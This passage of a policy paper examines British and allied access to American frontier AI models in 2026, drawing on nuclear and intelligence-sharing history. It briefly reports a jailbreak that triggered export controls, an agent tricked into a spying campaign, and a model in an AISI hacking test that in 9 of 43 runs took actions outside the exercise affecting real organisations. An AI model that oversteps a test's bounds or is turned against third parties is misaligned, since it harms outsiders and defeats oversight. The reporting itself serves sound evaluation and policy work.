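- test at least one publicly accessible model together;
- collaborate on technical research;
- explore exchanges of staff;
- share information, as far as national laws and their contracts allow.

Donelan told Parliament two weeks later that the memorandum would let the institutes follow through on commitments made at Bletchley Park (UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024)). The AI Safety Institute said in a one-line announcement that the partners would "share model access", but the official summary contains no such promise.

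This commitment is much weaker than the UKUSA Agreement's duty to share without being asked. Raimondo could not promise access to models that belonged to private companies, whereas the NSA controlled the intercepts it agreed to share. The condition about contracts reflects this difference, because a developer can give one institute a model on terms that bar that institute from sharing its findings with the other.

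The institutes soon went beyond the memorandum, which had mentioned testing only a publicly accessible model. UK AISI reported in November 2024 that they had jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The arrangement worked well while both governments and Anthropic supported it, but neither the American government nor Anthropic had promised Britain that it would continue.

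### Restrictions in 2026

| Date | What happened | Form it took | What allies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limited Mythos to selected organisations | A company decision | Use by most foreign firms and governments, though AISI could test it |
| 2 June | Washington arranged to see the most capable models first | An executive order, with voluntary participation | The chance to test as early as US agencies |
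| 12 to 30 June | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | An export-control letter | All use and, on the letter's wording, all testing |
| 1 September | Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations | A company decision, made in contact with the US government | Use by foreign firms, and AISI's testing before release |
| 24 September to 11 October, as reported | The White House wanted US agencies to test new models before AISI | A request | AISI's testing before release |

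When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that at first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate the model. European Union institutions openly demanded access. A British bank outside the group of 50 could not use AISI's testing access to check its own systems. Anthropic then planned to add another 70 organisations, but the White House objected, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve them all.

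In early June the White House published an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It creates a voluntary process for companies to show "covered models" to the US government before any other "trusted partner" sees them. The government uses a classified threshold to decide which models are covered. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which publicly states when the AI Office can require access to a model. The order did not end allies' access to any model, but it placed them behind the US government. Anthropic announced on the day of the order that it was giving more organisations access to Mythos, partly to satisfy the Europeans.

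### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, told the company by letter that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. Like the McMahon Act of 1946, the letter made no exception for allies. Anthropic decided it could comply only by shutting down both models for everyone, so American customers lost access too.

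The government acted on a report of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), security researchers at Amazon reportedly found the flaw, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about it. The letter followed within about a day. Anthropic said that Lutnick had given no specific details of the security concern. It is unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's claim.

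The legal basis was also uncertain. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on rules that treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as exporting it. Lawyers disagree about whether these rules cover remote use, because when someone in London sends a question to a model in Virginia, the software stays in Virginia. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, sued on 23 June, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

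The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic since March, when the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk for seeking limits on military use of its models. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, though his criticism of the directive does not depend on it. If that suspicion is correct, allied users lost access because of a dispute that did not involve their governments. European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in France that month, but according to RUSI they did not discuss the directive.

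The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. It can reimpose them when it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Anthropic and the administration went ahead with Project Glasswing, the programme for sharing Mythos with organisations that defend software. Anthropic had earlier said it would add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

Meanwhile, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story, reports that officials had begun deciding which companies could use the latest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI used to make themselves. The story relies on two unnamed sources, and a White House official denied that the government approves releases. But OpenAI had already staggered its release of GPT-5.6 because of the administration's concerns. A foreign bank that wanted an advanced model to defend itself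 now had to worry about how both the developer and the US government viewed the bank.

### AISI loses its place in September

Britain's testers lost access later in the year, less publicly. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. Anthropic gave the model to similar American organisations but did not give it to AISI to test before the launch, according to Kelly (2026), *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic had never before left AISI out of pre-release testing. The company said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the government to extend access to partners at home and abroad.

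On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the models named in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Trump and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, met at the United Nations the same day. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

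Anthropic seems to have complied, but OpenAI's response is less clear, and neither company would comment. A company can in principle refuse a request, but Anthropic had lost its two best models for 18 days in June and had good reason not to provoke the administration again.

Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House's intervention prompted Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1. This is uncertain because the model came out more than three weeks before anyone reported the request, though officials may have asked earlier in private. One official told Politico that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet AISI had tested Mythos and Fable before their release earlier in the year. Either the policy was newer than the official implied, or the Americans had previously finished their reviews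 early enough for AISI to run its own tests before release.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind after Narayan lobbied it privately. Developers could again show AISI their unreleased models, and this included Google DeepMind, which the September reports had not mentioned. The Straits Times carried a Reuters story that described the change as the Trump administration taking a softer stance on international AI safety. Two days before the Telegraph report, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, so the administration was becoming more interested in oversight generally.

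Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days from the first report of the request to the report of its reversal. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1. By 1 September, nearly six weeks before the reversal, AISI had missed its chance to test that model before release.

### Why Washington wanted to go first

The official who defended the request gave two reasons: the developers are American companies, and the United States wants to secure its own systems before sharing new models with partners. The second reason has some merit. In a US government test, Mythos found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours, according to Stanciuc. Any government would want time to fix such weaknesses before more people could use the model.

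Testing can also go wrong. When AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, it deliberately left the model connected to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI published a report on the incident on 4 August and no longer allows internet access by default in such tests. The official did not cite the incident as a reason for the request. It would have been a poor reason to trust American testers more, since Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed similar accidents days earlier.

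AISI is not obviously the most likely place for a model to leak from. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, told The Guardian in October that the AI companies lacked the security to stop a hostile state from stealing their models. He was warning about theft of the weights, which AISI does not need to hold to test a model.

The case for going first is stronger for Mythos 5.1, which only selected organisations could use, than for the models launched on 22 September. Once customers had the September models, withholding them from AISI did little to protect American systems. The White House may have been more concerned about the versions with fewer safeguards that developers give to testers. AISI lost early warning of the September models and special access to them, but it could probably still use the public versions.

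### What allies objected to

Allies depend on much of the same software as the United States. If American agencies use a new model to repair their systems first, a British hospital remains exposed in the meantime, and attackers may find the same weaknesses. Allies also can't act before their adversaries while they wait for access. Helen Popp, Estonia's ambassador for cyber affairs, argued before NATO's July summit that allies can use any capability available to their adversaries, provided that they move first.

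Governments also objected to being left out of the decision. Omran Sharaf, a minister in the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set controls on such technology, "rather than having something that gets imposed". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found it unclear "whether and on what terms" Britain would have access to advanced AI, even though it had been treated better than any other ally. Some observers called Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 part of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

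Trump told Axios that the difficulty was that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot", and that Europe was losing its way as a place for entrepreneurs. These remarks explain why the United States has something to withhold, but not why it should withhold it from allies. Europe did have some access by July, when the European Commission had GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model, but was still asking for Mythos.

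The Commission wanted privileged access to American models while insisting that its AI laws were not open to negotiation. RUSI notes that developers hesitate to give the EU's AI Office access because it is also their regulator. AISI has no power to punish developers, which probably helped it win their trust but also left Britain with no legal claim when the White House intervened.

### British and European responses

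In June a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced that they would help design what they called Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The European Commission proposed a package to build up European computing infrastructure and open-source software. RUSI expects the American restrictions to encourage such projects but doubts that the projects will bring real independence. A national model would give British users a system that Washington could not switch off, but Britain would still want AISI to test the next American model to find out what it can do.

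Britain also made agreements with other allies. UK AISI reports that it agreed in May to work more closely with its Australian counterpart and issued a joint statement with Germany on 30 June, the day the export restrictions ended. Two days after The Telegraph reported the American reversal, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership that dated from 2024. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they plan to exchange findings regularly on what frontier models can do and how to test them, share sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels, and explore exchanging staff and coordinating evaluations. The agreement uses an existing intelligence partnership to share information about AI, although only two of that partnership's five members signed it.

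Britain and Norway signed a statement of intent in Oslo on 12 November. It covers computing infrastructure, military uses of AI, and sharing methods between AISI and Norway's AI body. According to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law.

These partners can pool what they learn, and a shared set of tests would save each of them work. But neither Canada nor Norway can give Britain access to an unreleased model from Anthropic or OpenAI. If Washington cut off AISI's access again, the partners would have less to share, because AISI's tests of American models are much of what Britain contributes.

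Burnham has since tried to make independent testing an international expectation. He told MPs on 30 November that outside experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and might work inside the companies, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the autumn Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use it, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. So far he has asked the companies to cooperate with AISI and has not proposed compelling them, though there are proposals for firmer terms of access.

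### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In December, access to discoveries made with AI models became an issue, in addition to access to the models themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects banking, government communications and much else, and had told the US government. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause such research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, but the companies' statement did not announce a pause.

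AISI's agreements cover testing models and do not give it a right to see what developers have discovered with them. The UKUSA Agreement comes closer to giving that access because it covers codebreaking methods, but it lets either side withhold a method and binds the two governments, not the companies that made the discoveries.

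## Do the conditions that sustained past sharing hold for frontier AI?

Only some of these conditions hold. Britain and the United States face many of the same attackers, and their AI testers work together. But Britain has no legal claim to American models, can't build comparable ones, and has less to offer the Americans than its codebreakers did in 1946. Political scientists' work on when states share intelligence and nuclear technology helps show which of these gaps matter most.

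### Why states share secrets

The political scientist James Igoe Walsh argues in *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing* that the main obstacle to sharing intelligence is the fear that a partner will cheat, or "defect". A supplier can invent intelligence, withhold it or exaggerate how good its sources are. A recipient can pass the material to someone else, or unknowingly employ a spy who does. Both kinds of cheating are hard to detect because agencies hide their sources even from allies.

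Walsh finds that states often manage this risk through hierarchy. The stronger partner interprets the agreement, checks that the weaker one complies and punishes breaches. The weaker partner accepts this supervision in return for intelligence, money or protection. Walsh expects such arrangements when both sides have a lot to gain, cheating would do serious damage and the stronger partner has the resources to supervise.

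His clearest example is West Germany. After the war the Americans needed intelligence on Soviet forces in eastern Europe, and the best local source was the Gehlen Organization, a group of former German army intelligence officers. Some had been Nazis, and American officials feared that Soviet agents had infiltrated the group. The CIA attached its own people to every department, received all the reports and insisted on knowing who worked there. The United States also provided much of the group's funding, and it kept this control until shortly after West Germany joined NATO in 1955.

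Britain got looser terms because its foreign policy was closer to Washington's. The discovery of Soviet spies in Britain did not end the exchange, which Walsh thinks was partly because the Americans knew they had been just as careless. When Canada's prime minister told Truman in 1945 about Soviet spying in Britain and Canada, Truman replied that it "would not be surprising" and that there must be similar spying in the United States.

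The German case supports Walsh's theory better than the British one. Walsh wrote in 2007, before the American and British governments published the UKUSA Agreement, so he had to rely partly on what outsiders believed it contained. He lists a ban on spying on each other among its controls, but the main clauses contain no such ban and impose most duties equally on both countries. The United States probably influenced British codebreakers less through the agreement than by paying more of the costs and having more intelligence to withhold.

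Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, used a new dataset to study why states transfer sensitive nuclear technology to countries without the bomb, as France did to Israel from 1959 to 1965. He found that strategy explained these transfers better than money did (Kroenig 2009). In a 2010 summary of his book *Exporting the Bomb*, he argues that powerful states lose most when the bomb spreads, because they can no longer credibly threaten a country that has it and their offers of protection are worth less. A state is therefore more likely to help a country that it could not have invaded anyway, or one that shares its enemy. It is less likely to help if it relies for protection on a superpower that objects.

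This fits the American refusal of 1946, when Britain had no bomb and the United States had the most to lose from others getting one. It does not directly cover the 1958 exchange, because Britain had its own weapons by then. But the same reasoning suggests why Congress found it easier to help a country that had already built a bomb, since most of the loss to the United States had already happened.

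Civil nuclear technology has spread much more freely. Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*. He argues that governments sign them to strengthen their allies, to win over the enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. In *Atomic Assistance*, he adds that suppliers have inadvertently helped to spread nuclear weapons in this way. One of his cases is American aid to Iran, which lasted from 1957 until the 1979 revolution. A supplier can therefore have good reasons to help a friendly government and still regret it after that government loses power.

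### Six conditions in four cases

Kroenig and Fuhrmann both find that a common threat encourages sharing. Walsh adds two more conditions, that both sides gain and that they can protect themselves against leaks. The history of nuclear sharing suggests another three: a firm legal basis, routine contact between staff, and a partner that can manage without help.

| Condition | Nuclear, 1943–46 | Nuclear, since 1958 | Signals intelligence, since 1946 | Frontier AI, since 2023 |
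|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common threat | Germany and Japan, until their defeat | The Soviet Union, then Russia | The Soviet Union, then many others | Criminals and hostile states that use AI |
| Something valuable in return | Early research and some scientists, later mainly uranium ore | Weapons expertise, plutonium and bases | Daily intercepts, codebreakers and listening sites | Test results and testing expertise |
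| Protection against leaks | Poor, with Soviet spies inside the project | Tighter vetting, after several spy cases | Common security rules, despite spies | Good for the weights, which testers do not hold |
| Firm legal basis | A secret executive agreement, which Congress overrode | An Act of Congress and a treaty | A secret agreement that no law forbade | Voluntary agreements and a memorandum of intentions |
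| Routine staff contact | Close at Los Alamos, minimal at the plants | Joint working groups | Close, with American staff based in Britain | Regular between testers, but none in model training |
| Partner able to go it alone | Not yet | Yes | Partly | Not at the frontier |
| Result | Ended after three years | Continues, after a lean period in the 1960s | Continues | Two interruptions in 2026, both reversed |

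Whether the United States got something valuable in return best separates the arrangement that broke down from the two that lasted. By 1946 the Americans expected little from British atomic scientists but were still receiving British intercepts every day. Britain's ability to build weapons on its own also separates the two nuclear arrangements. But Britain had more to offer in 1958 because it had built its own weapons, so the two conditions changed together and it is hard to tell which mattered more.

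The legal row is less clear-cut. The 1958 exchange rests on a treaty and an Act of Congress, while two officers signed UKUSA in secret. But no law forbade officials to share under either arrangement, as one eventually did under the wartime nuclear partnership.

A common threat only partly explains why allied sharing lasted. *The Coalition* (2025), an essay by the MIRI Technical Governance Team calling for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, argues that coalitions last only as long as the threat they face. The wartime nuclear partnership fits that pattern, but most of the essay's examples are alliances between rivals, such as the Chinese Nationalists and Communists who joined forces against Japan. British and American codebreakers, by contrast, kept sharing after Germany and Japan surrendered, and the surviving nuclear and intelligence arrangements both outlasted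 the Soviet Union.

Soviet agents penetrated all three of the older arrangements, so spies alone can't explain why only one ended. The West German case shows that a state can share with people it distrusts if it supervises them closely enough. Staff contact doesn't guarantee access either. Five Eyes officers working inside American intelligence agencies could not see everything, and *Beyond NOFORN* (Corbett and Danoy, 2022) recommends exempting them from the NOFORN caveat, which bars foreigners from seeing a document.

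There are too few cases to rank the conditions with confidence. The table has six possible explanations for three older outcomes, all involving the same two countries. The outcomes also influenced one another. Walsh writes that Britain kept sharing intelligence after the war partly in the hope of getting American help with atomic weapons. And anyone who lists such conditions already knows how the older cases turned out, which makes it easy to pick ones that fit.

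With that caution, frontier AI best meets the conditions on leaks and staff contact, which explain the least about why past sharing lasted. It does worst on law and self-reliance, which explain more. Allied access to frontier AI is also only about three years old, about as old as the wartime nuclear partnership was when Congress ended it.

### What allies can offer

Allies face a real common threat. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations, and the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Such attackers can threaten any country that runs the same software.

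Britain contributes by testing models. In July 2026, between the two interruptions, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their cooperation evidently did not depend on whether AISI had access to American models at the time. But the American government can test models without British help, so it needs AISI's results much less than it needed British intercepts in 1946.

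Other allies have more to bargain with. The semiconductor supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, as AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) points out. American developers are also short of computing power. In March 2026 Anthropic limited how much paying customers could use its models at busy times, and by May it had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity from a competitor, xAI. Europe could gain influence by building data centres that American companies need.

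Like uranium ore in the 1940s, chips and data centres keep their value as the Americans learn more. So far, however, they have not secured early access. The EU got Mythos about two months after American organisations did, whereas Britain, which makes none of the key chip equipment, could test it from the start. Trust and expertise have done more than supplies to gain access, but no European government has yet tried withholding supplies to get a model.

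### A secret that companies own and sell

The US government owned the wartime bomb project, and the NSA controls its own intercepts, but companies own frontier models. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) counts 51 notable machine-learning models built by firms in 2023 and only two built by governments. An ally therefore needs a company to agree and the US government not to object, and it can lose access if either changes its mind. The reversal in October 2026 removed the government's objection, but a company can still refuse.

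Private ownership also gives allies some help inside the United States, because American companies want foreign customers and employ foreign staff. General Groves had no foreign customers to consider when he kept the British out of Hanford. A week into the June restrictions, AI Frontiers' article on Europe predicted that access would return, partly because the order covered foreign nationals working in American laboratories, whom Anthropic needed to develop its next models. The government lifted the restrictions less than two weeks later.

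Commercial sale also changes the effect of refusing an ally access. Britain could not have bought a plutonium plant in 1946 at any price. If an American company plans to sell a model in Britain within weeks, withholding it from British testers gives them less warning but does not keep the model secret for long. Early access matters most for models like Mythos, which the developer does not sell to everyone.

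### Weights, interfaces and time

An ally that held a model's weights could keep using it whatever Washington decided, which is why allies might want the weights and why the Americans have a strong reason to refuse. Klyman and Piliero note that moving reactors, fuel and scientists across borders is relatively easy to notice, whereas almost nothing can stop a model from spreading once it is openly available. Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards cheaply. Even with American bomb designs, Britain would still have needed plants and years of work to make plutonium, whereas it would need only enough computers to use a model whose weights it held.

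Testing through an interface avoids most of this danger, because the developer can see what the testers ask and end their access at once. In Walsh's terms, the developer can supervise the testers with little effort. This arrangement is closer to the CIA's control of the Gehlen Organization than to UKUSA, under which each country ran its own listening stations.

But Walsh also argues that the stronger partner must reassure the weaker one that it won't exploit its position. It can do this by relying on the weaker partner for some of the work or by building shared facilities. The Americans did both with West Germany, where they paid for new listening posts on the border. AISI has no comparable reassurance. The United States could provide some by leaving part of its own testing to AISI, but in September the White House asked that American agencies test new models first.

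Partners have questioned American reliability before. In *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing*, a review of Walsh's later book for a CIA journal, Webb says that people usually ask how reliable Washington's partners are. After WikiLeaks published masses of American military and diplomatic documents, Webb asked whether partners might find the United States untrustworthy and share less. In 2026 allies worried instead that Washington would deliberately withhold what it had been sharing.

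Interruptions in access do more damage with frontier AI than they did with nuclear technology. A plutonium plant design that Britain lacked in 1946 was still useful to it in the 1950s, but AI developers replace their best models within months. The reversal in October came too late for AISI to test Mythos 5.1 before its launch. AISI could still study the model later, but its findings could no longer influence the release.

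In this respect AI is closer to intelligence than to nuclear technology, but halting intelligence sharing hurts both countries, whereas halting AI access mainly hurts Britain. When the US government stops AISI from testing a model, Britain immediately loses its early warning, while the United States loses only a second assessment of the model.

### When an ally wants to check the system

In 1943 Britain wanted a share in the bomb, whereas AISI tests American models partly because people in Britain will use them and because attackers may use them against Britain. The weaker partner is now checking the stronger partner's work, which reverses the supervision that Walsh describes.

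The host state may dislike that more than sharing a capability. Trump has said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). AISI is a national body with no power over releases, so the description fits it badly. But the remark suggests that some American officials see outside testing as interference, even when the tester is an ally.

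Cooperation on nuclear safety is a closer parallel. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) discusses a 2024 study by Ding of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that more complex safety technologies required more trust between the two sides, because each risked exposing sensitive information. AI testing has the same difficulty, because the tests that reveal most about a model also require the most access to it. But Britain and the United States start with far more trust in each other than the United States and those rivals had.

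### The dispute over nuclear comparisons

Many writers think that comparing AI with nuclear weapons does more harm than good. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives three reasons. First, AI has uses across the whole economy, while the most important use of nuclear technology has been weapons. Second, AI has no ingredient as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. The closest equivalent is advanced chips, which smugglers have reportedly taken to China in large numbers. Third, even one old bomb changes a country's position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises gradually as it improves.

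Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear technology has a fairly clear line between civil and military use. A country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade. No such line separates a model that helps chemists find new drugs from one that helps someone make a nerve agent.

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the head of an AI company, who can release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. Gibbons finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving individuals so much power. But unlike a bomb, which does its damage directly, a model causes harm later, when other people misuse it. Nuclear weapons also have no equivalent of a public release.

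Hatz accepts most of these differences but defends a limited use of the comparison. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many did not depend on the two technologies being alike. Some borrowed concepts, such as deterrence, to describe competition between states more precisely. Others used nuclear failures as warnings, or cited the bold proposals of the 1940s to show that governments had once taken international control seriously. Even finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. She also acknowledges that there has been only one nuclear age to learn from.

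Most of this argument is about how to stop dangerous technology from spreading or how to regulate it at home, so the critics' points count for less when the question is whether an ally can rely on an American promise. Congress overrode the Quebec Agreement because it was a secret executive agreement, and could have overridden a secret agreement about radar or codes in the same way. But the point about gradual value does matter here. Britain had no nuclear deterrent in 1946 because it had no bomb, while an ally that loses access to the newest model can still use last year's or a competitor's. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available to Europeans, and AI Frontiers' article on Europe judged it comparable to Fable.

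### Would allies build their own models?

Woodward and Rogoyski warn that countries which fear losing access will build substitutes. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), which summarises their paper, gives the example of satellite navigation. The possibility that the United States would deny others its GPS signal was enough for Europe to fund Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou.

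The comparison is persuasive about motives. Countries mainly feared being denied GPS, whereas Washington did cut off Fable and Mythos. Britain and France also built their own bombs after the Americans shut them out. Prestige and industrial policy probably contributed to the satellite systems too, so fear of denial may not have been sufficient on its own. That fear is still a good reason to expect allies to spend more on their own AI. The same AI Frontiers commentary on non-proliferation similarly argues that export controls mostly delay others, because they encourage them to find substitutes.

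The comparison is weaker on whether the substitutes would work. A navigation system has a fixed job, so once Galileo could tell people where they were, it did not matter much that GPS had done so first. Britain's 1952 bomb was likewise still a nuclear weapon, even though the United States had built one earlier. But the AI frontier keeps moving, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of the leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. If that continued, a country that took three years to match today's leading models would find that those at the new frontier cost 8 to 43 times as much.

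Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. Money alone may not close the gap. AI Frontiers' article on Europe notes that Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and still had weaker models than OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, the Tony Blair Institute expects economies of scale to keep frontier development in the hands of a few. The University of Surrey calls direct competition with the United States and China "all but impossible" for a country like Britain.

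Allies could pool their efforts. AI Frontiers' article on Europe suggests the Eurofighter Typhoon, a combat aircraft that several European governments bought together, as a model. It treats the merger of two AI companies, Germany's Aleph Alpha and Canada's Cohere, as a first step. *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open* (Ballesteros and Lundblad, 2026) argues that Europe's future choices depend on the capacities it builds now. A joint programme would have a better chance than a national one, but Europe has been moving slowly. By June 2026 the EU had scaled down its plans for very large AI computing centres and repeatedly delayed a law meant to support them.

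An open-weight model is a cheaper fallback, and the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 indicates how capable it would be. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. In 41 tests of exploiting software flaws, it never took full control of the target, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have found the gap smaller.

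Such a model would be good enough for most office work, but a bank using it would be at a disadvantage against attackers with a better one. The fallback may not be dependable either, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The United States has reportedly considered restricting their use at home. If it asked its allies to do the same, the University of Surrey warns, one government would control both their main supply of AI and their substitute for it.

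## What terms would make allied access to frontier AI harder to withdraw?

Allies that can't build comparable models will want firmer terms of access to American ones. The nuclear and intelligence agreements suggest six such terms. None could stop an American government determined to cut allies off, because the models run on computers under its jurisdiction. But a law could restrain a president acting alone, and the other terms would make withdrawal slower, more visible or more damaging to the United States.

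Testing by allied governments is the most realistic kind of access to protect. Developers will sell allies ordinary use of most models anyway, and the US government is unlikely to let allies hold the model weights.

### Authority in a public law

Roosevelt hid the Quebec Agreement from Congress, but Congress authorised the nuclear exchange of 1958. For AI, the closest thing to a legal framework is the executive order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order doesn't mention allied governments or define the "trusted partners" who may see a model early, and it states that it creates no enforceable rights against the United States.

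Congress could authorise American agencies to test models with named allies and share the results. The same law could exempt those allies' official testers from export licences unless the president told Congress of a specific danger. Each agreement with an ally would go before Congress, as the British nuclear agreement did. Any secret thresholds would go in a classified annex.

Congress might refuse to protect allied access by law, or attach conditions that leave allies worse off. When members of Congress learned in 1947 that Britain had a veto over American use of the atomic bomb, they demanded an end to it. A law that only permits sharing also doesn't require the president to share, as Britain found when the nuclear exchange shrank in the 1960s. To make access hard to withdraw, Congress would have to limit the president's power to suspend it, which goes further than the 1958 law.

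The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment* proposes the smaller step of publishing the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Allies would at least know how to qualify, and could object if they met the criteria and still lost access.

### Sharing by default

Under the UKUSA Agreement, officials share intelligence unless they have grounds to withhold it. The executive order instead treats withholding as the default. Developers can give American agencies up to 30 days with a powerful model before anyone else sees it, and they choose the other early users together with the government. Allies can't rely on the 30 days as a limit on the American head start because the framework is voluntary.

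If sharing were the default, AISI would receive each such model soon after its American counterpart, CAISI, along with CAISI's findings. An official who wanted to withhold something would have to cite a listed exception, such as an unrepaired weakness in classified systems or a security breach at AISI. Adopting UKUSA's distinction between products and methods would also be useful, because it would make warnings about what a model can do hard to withhold while giving officials more freedom to withhold techniques for defeating its safeguards.

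The NSA could help run this system. Its director decides which models the order covers, and the agency already exchanges intelligence with GCHQ every day.

The main weakness is that officials can interpret exceptions broadly. A "national security" exception, for example, could cover almost any hacking model. Governments also can't share what a company declines to provide, so they would need matching contracts with developers. Even then, a contract alone would not guarantee access. The *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* objects that Australia lost access in June despite having an agreement with Anthropic.

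### Notice before a suspension

The same letter calls the June cut-off the first demonstration that Washington could switch off frontier AI for allies "without prior notice or consultation". Under the Mutual Defence Agreement, by contrast, either Britain or the United States must give a year's notice to end the exchange of information.

A year is too long for AI, because developers replace their best models within months. Washington might also need to act within hours if a safeguard failed. A workable rule would let it suspend access at once if it gave written reasons the same day, met the ally within a few days and accepted an automatic end date. Under a two-week limit, for example, officials would have had to renew the 18-day restriction of June 2026 and explain why.

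Consultation can be a formality, as it was when the Americans asked for British consent to use the atomic bomb. A fixed end date for any suspension protects an ally better than a right to be consulted, because access returns unless an official acts to stop it.

### Third-party rules and common security standards

Both the nuclear and intelligence arrangements restrict passing secrets to outsiders. A similar rule for AI would prevent AISI from giving another government or company sensitive details of an unreleased model without permission from the developer and Washington. This would address an American worry. According to The Strategist's *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI*, White House officials were alarmed when a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff in Singapore to give China access to Mythos.

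The partners would also need common standards for vetting testers, recording what they do and isolating test networks from the internet. These standards should apply to American testers and developers too, since both British and American organisations had accidents in 2026. When AISI's tests of Mythos 5 went wrong, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on the same day in October. Common standards could make it routine for testers and developers to publish their investigations together.

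A strict rule on sharing with third parties could also block useful warnings. Britain has promised to exchange findings with Canada, but many of its most valuable findings will be about American models. The partners could therefore agree to release warnings more freely than technical details. CEPA even raises the possibility of sharing some warnings with China, for example about a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

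Security rules can become an excuse to prevent testing altogether. The first recommendation from Hurel and colleagues is that security concerns should not impede evaluations critical to safety.

### Exchanged staff

American codebreakers worked at Bletchley Park, and nuclear scientists still meet in joint working groups. The 2024 memorandum already raised the idea of exchanges between AI testers. A British tester based at CAISI could learn of a planned restriction early and explain the harm it would do. An American at AISI could reassure US officials about security there.

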